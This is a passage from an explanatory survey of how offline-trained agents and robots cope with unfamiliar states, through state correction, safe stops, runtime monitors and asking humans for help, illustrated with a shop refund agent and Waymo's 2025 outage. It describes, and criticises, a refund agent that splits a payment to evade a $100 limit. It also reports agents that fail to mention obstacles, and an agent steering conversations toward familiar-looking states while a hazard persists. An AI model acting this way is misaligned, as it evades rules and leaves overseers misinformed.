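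An adaptive agent tries one replacement, at an average extra cost of $1. If the customer accepts, the probability of the 90% model rises to 75% and the expected cost of the next replacement falls to $35. If she declines, the probability of the 90% model falls to 12.5% and the agent goes back to refunds. The first customer has a 60% chance of accepting, so the agent's expected saving over the next 100 damaged lamps is at least 0.6 × 100 × $5 = $300.

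A language model can adapt by responding to earlier outcomes in its prompt, while other agents plan with a learned model or update their own parameters. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to robot models while they are in use. But the evidence for designing offline training around later adaptation is still limited. Ni and colleagues argue for it without reporting experiments, and the clearest demonstrations they cite are simple problems much like the lamps. They also acknowledge that relaxing pessimism brings back the overestimated values that pessimism was meant to prevent, though simulating further ahead may reduce them.

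The lamp calculation works because a failed trial costs only $65 and the agent gets another chance. Suppose the agent instead tries telling heater customers to keep using their heaters until replacements arrive. If a customer then has a fire, the agent learns from it too late to help that customer. In a Heaven or Hell problem, it would also have no later decisions in which to use what it learned.

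The Bayesian calculation can also underestimate such risks. The estimated risks of untried actions depend on which models the designers included and what probability they gave each one. If no model includes fires, the calculation omits the risk that the trial will start one. Even if some models do, an agent that maximises its average reward will accept a small chance of disaster for a large enough expected gain. Ni and colleagues reply that adaptive agents can be risk-averse and that some conservatism may still be necessary.

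Where mistakes are irreversible, designers can let the agent keep its memory while restricting its experiments. If a product recall brings 60 emails in a week, the agent can learn from how staff answer the first and apply that to the other 59, without trying anything risky itself.

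## Returning to familiar states or stopping

A robot that leaves its usual path can try to return to a position that the demonstrations cover and continue from there. With this approach, called *state correction*, the robot may not need to know the right action for its new position. *Back to the Manifold* (2022), an early study that used real robots, points out that ordinary offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering from an unseen starting state or an outside disturbance.

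### How a policy learns to return

Ordinary logs contain few examples of agents recovering from unfamiliar states, so state-correction methods generate artificial training cases. SCAS, a method by Mao and colleagues, starts from a logged step. If demonstrators always drove a small robot down the middle of a corridor, one such step might take it from position s to s′, a metre further along and still in the middle. SCAS adds random noise to s to create an artificial position ŝ, perhaps 20 cm to the left.

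The policy then proposes an action at ŝ, and a movement model fitted to the log predicts where that action leads. If the policy drives straight ahead, as the demonstrators did, the model predicts that the robot will still be 20 cm off centre. Training makes the policy more likely to reach the logged position s′, so it learns to steer right.

Some familiar states are worth more than others, and SCAS gives more weight to the valuable ones. In simplified form, the policy maximises its estimated reward together with the average of

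exp(α · (V(s′) − V(s))) · log M(s′|ŝ, π(ŝ))

where M is the model's probability of reaching s′, V is the estimated future reward from a state, and α sets how much value counts. Suppose two logged steps start from the same state, and one ends in a state worth 3 and the other in a state worth 1. With α = 1, the first gets e², or about seven, times the weight of the second. The same term also discourages unseen actions in familiar states, because those actions tend to lead away from the logged next state.

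An earlier method, state deviation correction (SDC), has no such weighting. *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2022) also adds noise to the state and predicts the result of the policy's action. It compares this prediction with a second model's prediction of where the demonstrators would have gone from the undisturbed state. The policy may maximise value only while the average gap between the two predictions, measured by MMD, stays below 0.05. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that this can force the agent back to the data mechanically, ignoring reward available where it is. If someone pushes the corridor robot to within a few centimetres of its goal, for example, it should go to the goal before returning to familiar states.

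Zhang and colleagues tested SDC in a simulated room with an obstacle between the agent and its goal. On a vertical scale from −1 to 1, the logged runs all began at 0.8 or below, and the test runs all began between 0.8 and 0.9. BEAR and CQL followed the demonstrators' usual actions from the wrong starting point and failed, while SDC steered back to the demonstrated region and did far better. The amount of noise in training mattered a good deal, because too little left the policy untrained in unfamiliar states and too much put the logged destination too far away to be a useful target.

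Both SCAS and SDC need a model that predicts the next state, which is hard to build when the state is complicated. Jiang, Yao and Tan (2023), in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the need for one with a method called OSR. They train an inverse model, which takes two states and estimates the action that leads from the first to the second. The policy then learns to imitate the action this model estimates for getting from ŝ to s′. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this has the same effect as matching the demonstrators' next states directly.

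A weakness of the inverse model's training data is that each noisy copy of a logged step keeps the logged action. In the corridor, the copy therefore pairs moving from 20 cm left of the middle back to the middle with driving straight ahead, which would leave the robot 20 cm to the left. If the demonstrators never left the middle, the inverse model learns not to correct at all. It can learn to steer back only if the log also contains real steps from positions slightly off centre and the noise is small compared with that natural variation.

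### How well the trained policies cope with a push

On 12 simulated locomotion tasks, SCAS scored 810.1 in total and IQL scored 718.8. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot must get through a maze, SCAS scored 410.8 in total and IQL scored 392.4. When Mao and colleagues disturbed the agents' actions during testing, SCAS was more robust than the earlier methods they compared it with.

The standard scores are weak evidence about recovery, because nothing pushes the robots during those tests. *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) includes results for RORL, which smooths the policy so that small changes in the state matter less but doesn't train it to return to familiar states. RORL's scores on the same 12 tasks add up to 952, well above SCAS's total.

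Their own method, DASP, rewards any action that leads to a region with plenty of data, whereas SDC pulls the agent towards particular next states. The reward stops rising once the data density passes a threshold, so the agent gains nothing by seeking out the most typical state. DASP's total is 999 on the locomotion tasks, and 411.4 in the mazes, almost the same as SCAS.

Jiang and colleagues also tested robots while simulated forces pushed them into unfamiliar positions. For policies trained on medium-quality data, the table gives scores without pushes and with the strongest pushes.

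| Method | Running robot | Hopping robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RORL | 66.8 → 35.4 (−47%) | 104.8 → 82.1 (−22%) | 102.4 → 71.8 (−30%) |
| SDC | 47.1 → 34.0 (−28%) | 91.3 → 75.5 (−17%) | 81.1 → 65.3 (−19%) |
| OSR | 67.1 → 50.8 (−24%) | 105.5 → 94.7 (−10%) | 102.0 → 88.6 (−13%) |
| DASP | 70.4 → 54.6 (−22%) | 108.6 → 89.5 (−18%) | 108.6 → 89.1 (−18%) |

All three methods that train the policy to return lost a smaller share of their score than RORL. (The paper's reported losses for DASP are slightly smaller than its scores imply.) But SDC scored lower than RORL after the push on every robot, because it started from a lower score. A designer who expects pushes should compare the scores after the push rather than the percentage lost.

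State correction seems to help most when good data are scarce. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a mixture of 90% random and 10% expert data, SDC scored 70.2 on the running robot and CQL scored 34.7. But CQL beat SDC on the walking robot at 60% random data. Correcting too strongly also hurts performance. Raising the weight on DASP's density term from 0.1 to 100 cut its score on the running robot from 70.4 to 51.6.

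### Getting a robot back on course

Recent work on robots that handle objects deals with larger departures, such as a lost grip or a target knocked out of place. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 such situations in each of two simulators and had robot policies continue the original task from 200 of them. On the LIBERO tasks, all six policies succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starts, but even the policy that recovered most often did so in only 64.4% of attempts. The policy that did best from normal starts fell from 98.8% to 48%.

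In the other simulator, policies recovered in only 15% to 20% of attempts from situations that their own failures had created, while the best alternative policy recovered in 58% to 70%. Part of this gap comes from selection, because each situation came from a run that the original policy had already failed. Still, recovery was often possible, and a different policy may be better at it than the one that got stuck.

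Li and colleagues raised one policy's success rate from 64.4% to 74.0% by restarting it from 30 steps before it ran into trouble. The rate reached 77.0% when a trained monitor determined when to go back. They also trained a separate controller on other policies' successful recoveries. Letting this controller take over for 30 steps gave a success rate of 71.2%, or 75.5% with the monitor.

A simulator, however, can restore the entire scene, including every object the robot has moved. A real robot can retrace its arm movements, but this doesn't reverse changes such as spilled coffee. Li and colleagues took situations from failed runs, excluding those with irreversible damage and keeping only those from which four policies together had succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. The success rates therefore apply to situations known to be recoverable.

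*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) returns a real two-armed robot to an earlier position when it seems to be failing. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model selects moments from the demonstrations that are suitable for a restart, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. During the task, the policy repeatedly plans several movements ahead. If a new plan differs sharply from the one made a step earlier, the system treats this as a sign of failure. It then moves the arms back to their joint positions at the most recent restart point, deletes the old plan and lets the policy try again.

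Moving the arms back does not return a dropped object to its place. The system partly allows for this by comparing the robot's observations with every restart point, so it can switch to an earlier one if the scene now looks more like that stage. Zheng and colleagues consider the direct return safe in their tasks because nothing blocks the arms' path. For cluttered spaces, they suggest retracing the recent movements or using a motion planner. Retracing is attractive because the robot has just travelled that path without hitting anything, although a person may have reached into it since.

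Other designers ask people to demonstrate recoveries. For *SEVI* (2026), people steered robots by remote control in states close to failure, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times for a real robot inserting a USB plug. *SEVI* used these runs to train a separate recovery policy with TD3+BC, which kept the policy close to the human corrections. This policy takes over when the system's uncertainty is too high. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) switches to its recovery policy when the predicted risk of the main policy's action exceeds a threshold. *RESample* (2025) instead adds recoveries that start from states the trained policy reaches to the original demonstrations.

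Demonstrated recoveries can cover larger errors than random noise can, and they show movements that work. But a recovery policy is also confined to demonstrated behaviour, so it has its own unseen states, which are the failures that nobody thought to demonstrate.

### Where returning fails

Training with noise prepares the policy only for states close to the log. If the corridor robot trains with noise that has a standard deviation of 20 cm, a one-metre push sideways puts it five standard deviations from the middle. Gaussian noise produces a displacement that large less than once in a million draws, so the policy has almost certainly never practised there. The policy also relies on a movement model that has no data from that part of the corridor. Larger noise would cover the push, but the model would then have to predict the results of actions there.

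An agent may also be unable to return to a familiar state. The corridor robot can return to the middle because its movements are reversible. The shop can't undo the recall, and no reply will turn the heater email into an ordinary late return.

The agent could, however, make the conversation look familiar by asking for the order number, confirming that the purchase is fourteen months old and citing the returns policy. Each step would resemble hundreds of logged ones, but the customer would still have a dangerous heater. Rewarding an agent for reaching familiar states would encourage this behaviour.

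State correction therefore assumes that familiar states are safe. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) uses data density as a proxy for safety, and its agents became safer in most tests even without a record of which states were unsafe. The paper attributes this to the expert demonstrations in its datasets, which concentrate in safe regions. The assumption would fail for a log of staff who routinely ignored hazards, because its densest regions would be hazardous.

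Jiang and colleagues' check of DASP has a similar limitation. They counted a well-trained policy's actions as safe and random actions as unsafe, and DASP's score separated the two. For the running robot, it was 0.64 for the policy's actions and 0.38 for random ones. This confirms that the score can identify familiar results. A test of safety would need cases where the familiar action does harm, and these simulations contain none.

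### When doing nothing is safe

An agent that can't return to a familiar state may be able to wait by taking a *null action*, which is whatever the designers count as doing nothing, such as holding still or leaving an email unanswered. A null action is safe if the best result anyone can still achieve afterwards is as good as the best result available now.

A customer whose jumper doesn't fit loses little by waiting until morning. But if the recalled heater has a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of causing a fire that does $500,000 of damage, each day without a reply costs $5 on average. If 60 customers have written in about the same heater, the average cost is $300 a day, which doesn't show that someone could die.

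Stopping partway through a task can be worse than either finishing it or never starting. Suppose the agent has cancelled a customer's order and is about to place a replacement when a detector raises an alarm. If the agent stops there, the customer has neither order. Database software avoids this problem by grouping steps into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. The agent can do the same if it prepares all the steps first and commits them together. This doesn't work for steps outside the software, since the agent can't take back an email that a customer has read.

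Designers of a machine also have to decide what "doing nothing" means physically. A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding, but one that holds its position will keep pressing against a trapped hand. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, and a car that stops in a live motorway lane may be hit from behind.

The behaviour constraint can prevent the agent from stopping. If staff answered every email, the log contains no example of leaving one unanswered, so a support constraint would forbid it. MOReL's HALT state doesn't solve this problem because it exists only during training. Designers therefore have to add the null action as a separate rule. They also have to judge whether it is safe from what they know about the task, because the log doesn't show what happens when nobody replies.

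### Driving to a safe stop

Rules for automated driving treat a safe stop as something the vehicle has to achieve. The engineering standard SAE J3016 calls this goal a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads, sets out how a car should come to a stop. The car first signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the signal, although it may start immediately after a severe failure. It then slows to a standstill with its hazard lights on, at a target deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared.

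At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres during the ten seconds of waiting and another 163 metres while braking. It therefore has to drive competently for about 19 seconds after detecting that it needs help. That is feasible if the problem is still ahead, such as the end of the motorway. It is much less feasible if the car is already on a stretch of road that it can't interpret from its camera images, because the manoeuvre depends on the same cameras.

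"Minimal risk" means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. A hard shoulder is usually safer than a live lane, but the car has to change lanes to reach it. A stop that is safe for one car can also be harmful when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's stalled cars showed.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers face a similar problem when they want to use a complex controller that they can't fully verify. One answer is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple, verified controller runs alongside it. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region where that controller can keep it safe. Engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*.

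Suppose a learned policy drives a warehouse cart at up to 2 metres per second, and the simple controller just brakes, at 1 metre per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

v²/(2a) = 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres

If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every tenth of a second, the cart can travel 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore hand over at the first check that shows 2.2 metres or less.

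This monitor doesn't need to check whether the state resembles a demonstration, so it would stop the cart in front of an object that no demonstrator had seen, provided the sensor detected it. That is a considerable advantage over the detectors of unseen states, which missed many failures in tests. But engineers must be able to specify the danger in advance and know that the simple controller works. For example, if a wet floor halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 4 metres and the 2.2-metre rule fails.

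*SafeExplorer* (2026) notes that most research on safe reinforcement learning builds safety into the policy rather than handing control to a separate recovery policy. It describes a 2018 method that learns a recovery policy alongside the main one. The recovery policy takes over when its value estimates predict that it couldn't return from a state. A learned recovery policy can do more than brake, but its estimates are least reliable in states far from its training data, where the decision to hand over matters most. It therefore doesn't provide the assurance that Simplex gets from a verified controller.

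### Failing the task

The harm a refund agent might cause is harder to express as a distance or a speed, and developers of software agents have begun to rely on written norms. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft puts human control above finishing a task, but that Microsoft had not yet used it in training.

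Suppose the shop's payment system lets the agent refund up to $100 at a time, and a customer is owed $150. The system would accept two refunds of $75. Staff had no such limit, so the log has no example of how to handle a blocked refund. An agent trained to close cases has a reason to split the payment. Under a norm like Microsoft's, it should leave the refund unpaid and report the limit as the reason.

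The norm is sensible even though the customer is worse off for the moment and this workaround would have done no harm. An agent in an unseen state cannot easily judge which rules it can safely evade. The limit might exist to catch fraud, and the agent could not learn that from the log.

A rule to fail the task doesn't specify what state the agent should leave things in. If the agent has already told the customer that her money is on the way, it needs to correct that message. It also has to report the failure and list the steps it completed, because staff could otherwise take its silence to mean that the case is finished.

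The shop could also prepare an equivalent of pulling over. When a detector raises an alarm, the agent would send a fixed reply that staff had written and checked beforehand. It would acknowledge the message, promise an answer by the next day and ask the customer to unplug and stop using anything that might be unsafe. This is much better than silence for the heater customer, but the 25 or so ordinary customers who set off false alarms each day would get a delay and a slightly odd warning. The agent also can't keep the promise by itself, since a member of staff has to write the answer.

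## Asking for help

The shop's prepared reply to the heater customer delays the decision by a day, after which a member of staff has to make it. Referring a decision to staff in this way is called a *query*. The agent has to query rarely enough that staff can keep up, but often enough that it doesn't act alone where the log offers no guidance. Theorists have proposed two main rules for when to ask. Under the first, the agent asks when plausible accounts of what the demonstrator would do differ. Under the second, it asks when a case is too far from those the demonstrator has already answered.

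### An imitator that underestimates

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider an agent that never gets to start again. Their example is an agent that imitates a sales representative by email, since nobody can restart a client relationship after a bad message. The agent holds many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights each by how well it has predicted the demonstrator's choices so far.

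At each step the agent ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4% and α = 0.05, the third model needs 4.8% and stays, while the fourth needs 5% and drops out. The agent then applies a pessimistic rule to the models it has kept:

Pr(agent takes a) = the lowest probability that any kept model gives to a

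Pr(query) = 1 − the sum of those lowest probabilities over all actions

Suppose two models remain, and staff would either refund or replace a broken lamp. One model gives a refund a probability of 0.7 and a replacement 0.3, and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4. The agent uses the lower probability for each action, so it refunds with probability 0.6, replaces with probability 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining 0.1. If the models instead give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), the lower values are 0.2 and 0.1, so the agent asks with probability 0.7.

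If both models give (0.5, 0.5), the agent never asks. It picks either reply with equal probability, because both models predict that staff would in effect do the same. Queries therefore result from disagreement between the models about the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than from variety in the behaviour itself. For the heater, one plausible model might predict a refund with certainty because the goods are faulty, and another a refusal with certainty because the purchase is fourteen months old. The lowest probability the models give each reply is then zero, so the agent always asks.

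The answer changes the weights, so the agent is less likely to ask about the next recall. The agent's own choices never change the weights, so it can't become more confident in a habit just by repeating it.

### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantees depend on w, the weight that the agent initially gives to the correct model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the agent never discards this model. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, the chance of discarding it is at most 1%. As long as the agent keeps the model, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so if staff never delete customers' accounts, the agent never decides by itself to delete one.

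The second guarantee limits queries. If θ_t is the probability of a query at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then

E[Σ θ_t³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³, summing over all future steps

The sum is finite, so queries must become rarer, but they need not stop. A query probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this form and produce about 2,000 queries in the first million steps and another 4,300 in the next nine million.

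With four actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 10²⁰, so the agent could query at every step for the lifetime of any shop without reaching it. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

They also show that an event that is very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound on its probability under the imitator also shrinks slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's improbability. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, this one doesn't assume a limit on how bad the event could be. With that limit, the earlier guarantees treated a one-in-a-billion disaster as no worse than an everyday accident.

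The result about events holds only if the world responds to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. If customers discover that software is answering them, they may start testing which phrases get a refund, and its guarantee would then no longer apply.

### The travel agency

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agency that recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, the demonstrator sends four yes-or-no instructions to a colleague, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client, she answers yes to each instruction with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or one. With three clients and four instructions per client, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her behaviour.

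A client leaves once the recommendations seem to follow the wrong probabilities. A client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant leaves after a single recommendation without a star.

Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client left. It asked in 1.5% of all steps, but clients request recommendations in only three eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 per run, and the imitator never has to ask in the rest. It therefore referred about 4% of requests to the demonstrator, which is still a good result and much better than the bound.

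One run shows where the caution came from. At step 1,000, the kept models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to one combination of instructions for the second client. The imitator chose that combination by itself with the lowest of these probabilities, 0.11.

The example is favourable in that the demonstrator's true behaviour was one of the 531,441 models and each client always made the same kind of request.

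### Repairing the KL penalty

A KL penalty fails when the fitted reference policy gives too much probability to things the demonstrator would never do. In their 2024 paper on this failure, Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. Its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, as long as the correct model is among those kept, and a lower reference probability means a larger penalty. So for any policy π,

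KL(π‖pessimistic reference) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

An agent within 10 nats of the pessimistic reference is therefore within 10 nats of the staff's behaviour, which an ordinary fitted model can't guarantee. If the true probability of deleting an account is zero, one model that overestimates it at 1% makes no difference, because the agent uses the lowest probability from any model. Any policy that deletes accounts then has an infinite penalty.

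The same reasoning explains why taking the minimum protects against the reward-seeking "twins" in the paper's negative theorem. An extra model can lower an action's probability but never raise it. If the twin has enough weight to count, its disagreement with the other models makes the agent ask for help. Cohen and colleagues describe the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the reference may permit no action, as with the heater. The agent must then be able to decline to act, and ideally a person decides instead. Designers can discourage needless queries by scoring any unfinished task at zero. This encourages the agent to act whenever the penalty allows, so safety then depends on the reference being right.

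### Obstacles to a practical version

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator for a large neural network. The theoretical version compares a huge list of explicit models, while a language model is a single network that produces one set of probabilities. Designers could train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but the agent won't ask for help if all the networks have learned the same wrong rule. Cohen and colleagues call this approach a possible step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant alternatives.

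In language, small disagreements also add up over a reply. If there is a 1% chance at each token that the networks disagree enough to cause a query, a reply of 100 tokens leads to at least one query 63% of the time. The designers would probably have to compare whole replies, and they would need a way to recognise that two differently worded refusals are the same action.

The theory also requires the correct model to be on the list. People are too complicated for any list to contain an exact model of them, and Cohen and colleagues can only suggest that a good approximation would be enough. Even if the list contains the correct model, α has to be well below that model's weight, which the designers don't know. Setting α too high risks excluding the correct model, while setting it too low keeps implausible ones and leads to needless queries.

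Existing demonstrations help with part of this. The shop could update the weights on its 10,000 logged decisions before the agent starts work. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action at some step, the correct model's weight nearly doubles. But two models that differ only in how they treat recalls make the same predictions for the whole log, so the update doesn't change their relative weights. The agent has to ask about the first recall however long the log is.

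### Asking when nothing similar has an answer

The other approach replaces the list of models with a measure of distance between states. It still needs some assumption about the mentor, the person who answers the agent's queries. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent either keeps querying at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. The agent can avoid both outcomes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there is no danger of catastrophe.

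The algorithm in the later paper by Plaut and colleagues runs an ordinary learner as a default, which proposes an action in each state. The agent searches the past states in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If one of them is within a distance ε of the current state, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it. It also asks at random now and then, even in familiar states, so that the default keeps learning.

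This rule is stricter than a plain test for unfamiliar states because it compares the new state only with cases that received the proposed action. Suppose the default proposes to refuse a return after 40 days. A stored refund at 39 days doesn't count in favour of refusing, however close it is, so the agent needs a nearby refusal.

The proof relies on local generalization, the assumption that a decision borrowed from a similar state is nearly as good as the mentor's own. For n-dimensional states and T steps, the number of queries and the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward both grow at most in proportion to

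T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from constants and, for the shortfall, a logarithm. Both therefore shrink as a share of the steps. The mentor's reward in this comparison comes from the states the mentor would have reached, not from those the agent reached.

The exponent is close to 1 when states have many dimensions. The table ignores constants.

| Dimensions | Queries in a million steps | Share of steps | Extra time needed to halve the share |
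|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 16 times as many steps |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | more than 10⁶⁰ times |

At 500 requests a day, the shop would take five and a half years to reach a million requests. If those requests differed only in age, staff would answer an average of about 16 a day over that time. With ten relevant features they would answer about 270 a day, and with an embedding of several hundred numbers, nearly all 500.

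The cause is the number of cases the agent needs before every new one has a neighbour. If a single feature runs from 0 to 1, ten stored cases can put one in every tenth of the range. With ten features, the same spacing takes ten billion cases. These are worst-case figures, and real requests probably fill only a small part of the space. Plaut and colleagues also assume the agent starts with no data. They expect initial demonstrations to improve the bounds considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

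They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs exact distances, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unseen states, and part of it takes a lot of computation. The agent must also observe everything relevant about the state.

The two rules for asking would send different cases to staff. The pessimistic imitator would answer the Portuguese message about a cracked mug itself if every plausible model treated it as ordinary damage, while a distance rule would refer it if the embedding put Portuguese far from English. For the unopened item returned on day 31, an agent using the distance rule might refuse because a demonstrated refusal differs by only one day, but the imitator would refer the case because two return rules conflict. A shop would want both rules for asking if its staff could handle the queries.

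### Tests of agents that ask

Practical systems have used simpler signals than these. Cohen and colleagues review several experiments with agents that ask for help while they learn to imitate. In a 2017 system by Zhang and Cho, the agent asks when a separate network predicts that the agent's error will exceed a threshold. A 2019 system by Menda and colleagues hands control to the demonstrator when several imitators disagree, which made it more robust.

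Hoque and colleagues added a second, lower threshold in 2021. Once their agent starts asking for help, it continues until the predicted error falls below that threshold. This takes more queries in total but interrupts the person less often. That suits an office, where a clerk can answer ten recall emails in one sitting more easily than ten scattered over a day. But all of these experiments used environments that restart, so they don't test cases where an early mistake is permanent.

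*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which applies conformal calibration to a robot's plans. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The system keeps every step whose score passes the calibrated threshold, and asks a person if more than one remains. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which. The designers choose how often the kept steps should include the right one, but that rate holds only for tasks from the same source as the calibration tasks. KnowNo is therefore better suited to ambiguous instructions than to unseen states.

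For the harder case, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a set of varied environments with simulated experts. The agent has no contact with an expert during training. At test time it faces a changed environment and must decide when to act and when to hand over control. The shop's position is similar, since the designers can't train an agent on staff's answers to situations that haven't arisen. The benchmark also penalises asking for help, so an agent can't do well by asking all the time.

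Language models have often answered when they should have abstained. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that included some with missing information, false premises or no known answer. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. A carefully written prompt helped. These models are now more than a year old, but a related weakness persists in newer ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

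If an agent doesn't report an obstacle, people won't know to help. For example, if the refund agent can't open the customer's photograph of the heater and doesn't say so, staff have no reason to look at it themselves.

### The San Francisco power failure

The largest public test of asking for help was unplanned. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may first ask a remote worker to confirm it can go.

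According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The remote workers fell behind, and their delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It said that it had adopted the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

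In a later filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) states that its cars wait until a remote worker answers, which usually happens promptly. Some signals failed as early as noon, but the company saw no notable problems for several hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation checks.

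The city's account is less favourable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also made on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Firefighters had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic at the burning substation, where the first crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended new rides, because its cars were still on the streets.

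The people trying to help the cars also had to wait. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that the city doesn't keep its records for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power failure. Still, the substation incident shows that trouble began well before requests surged at 5 p.m.

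Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road.

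Koopman's criticism is fair, but it separates software from management too sharply. The rule for when cars requested help was part of the software, and it determined how many remote workers the company needed. A rule that works for a small fleet can fail for a large one even if each car drives the same way.

### Why queries arrive together

The proofs limit the total number of queries but not how many come at once. They also describe one agent with one mentor who answers immediately. Waymo had hundreds of cars running the same software, so whatever made one car unsure made the others unsure in the same hour.

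This can quickly become a problem. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The workers can answer 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day each car asks once an hour, which takes up a third of their capacity. In a power failure, suppose each car reaches a dark signal after every four minutes of driving and asks for help at each one. The workers can still answer only three requests per car per hour, so each car gets one answer every 20 minutes and spends 16 of those minutes standing still.

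Waymo keeps about 70 remote workers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a city hearing. More staff would shorten the wait, but paying enough of them to cover the worst hour of the year is expensive. It is better to apply one answer to many cars. Waymo can now mark a region as having a power failure, which gives every car there the missing context and reduces the number of requests. It has also added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. Similarly, the shop's staff could approve a rule for all 60 recall emails after seeing the first.

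A shared answer helps only with the situation it describes. Marking a region as having no power, for example, doesn't help cars deal with flooded streets. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo again paused its San Francisco service in November 2026, after several cars couldn't get through streets that a storm had flooded and caused traffic jams.

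### When the helper is slow or absent

An agent that asks for help is still acting while it waits, even if it stands still. In the theoretical models, the answer arrives before the next step, so waiting has no consequences. But a self-driving car that waits two minutes for an answer at an unlit traffic light has in effect chosen to block the junction. No demonstrator made that choice, and a proof based only on the number of queries and answers doesn't account for it.

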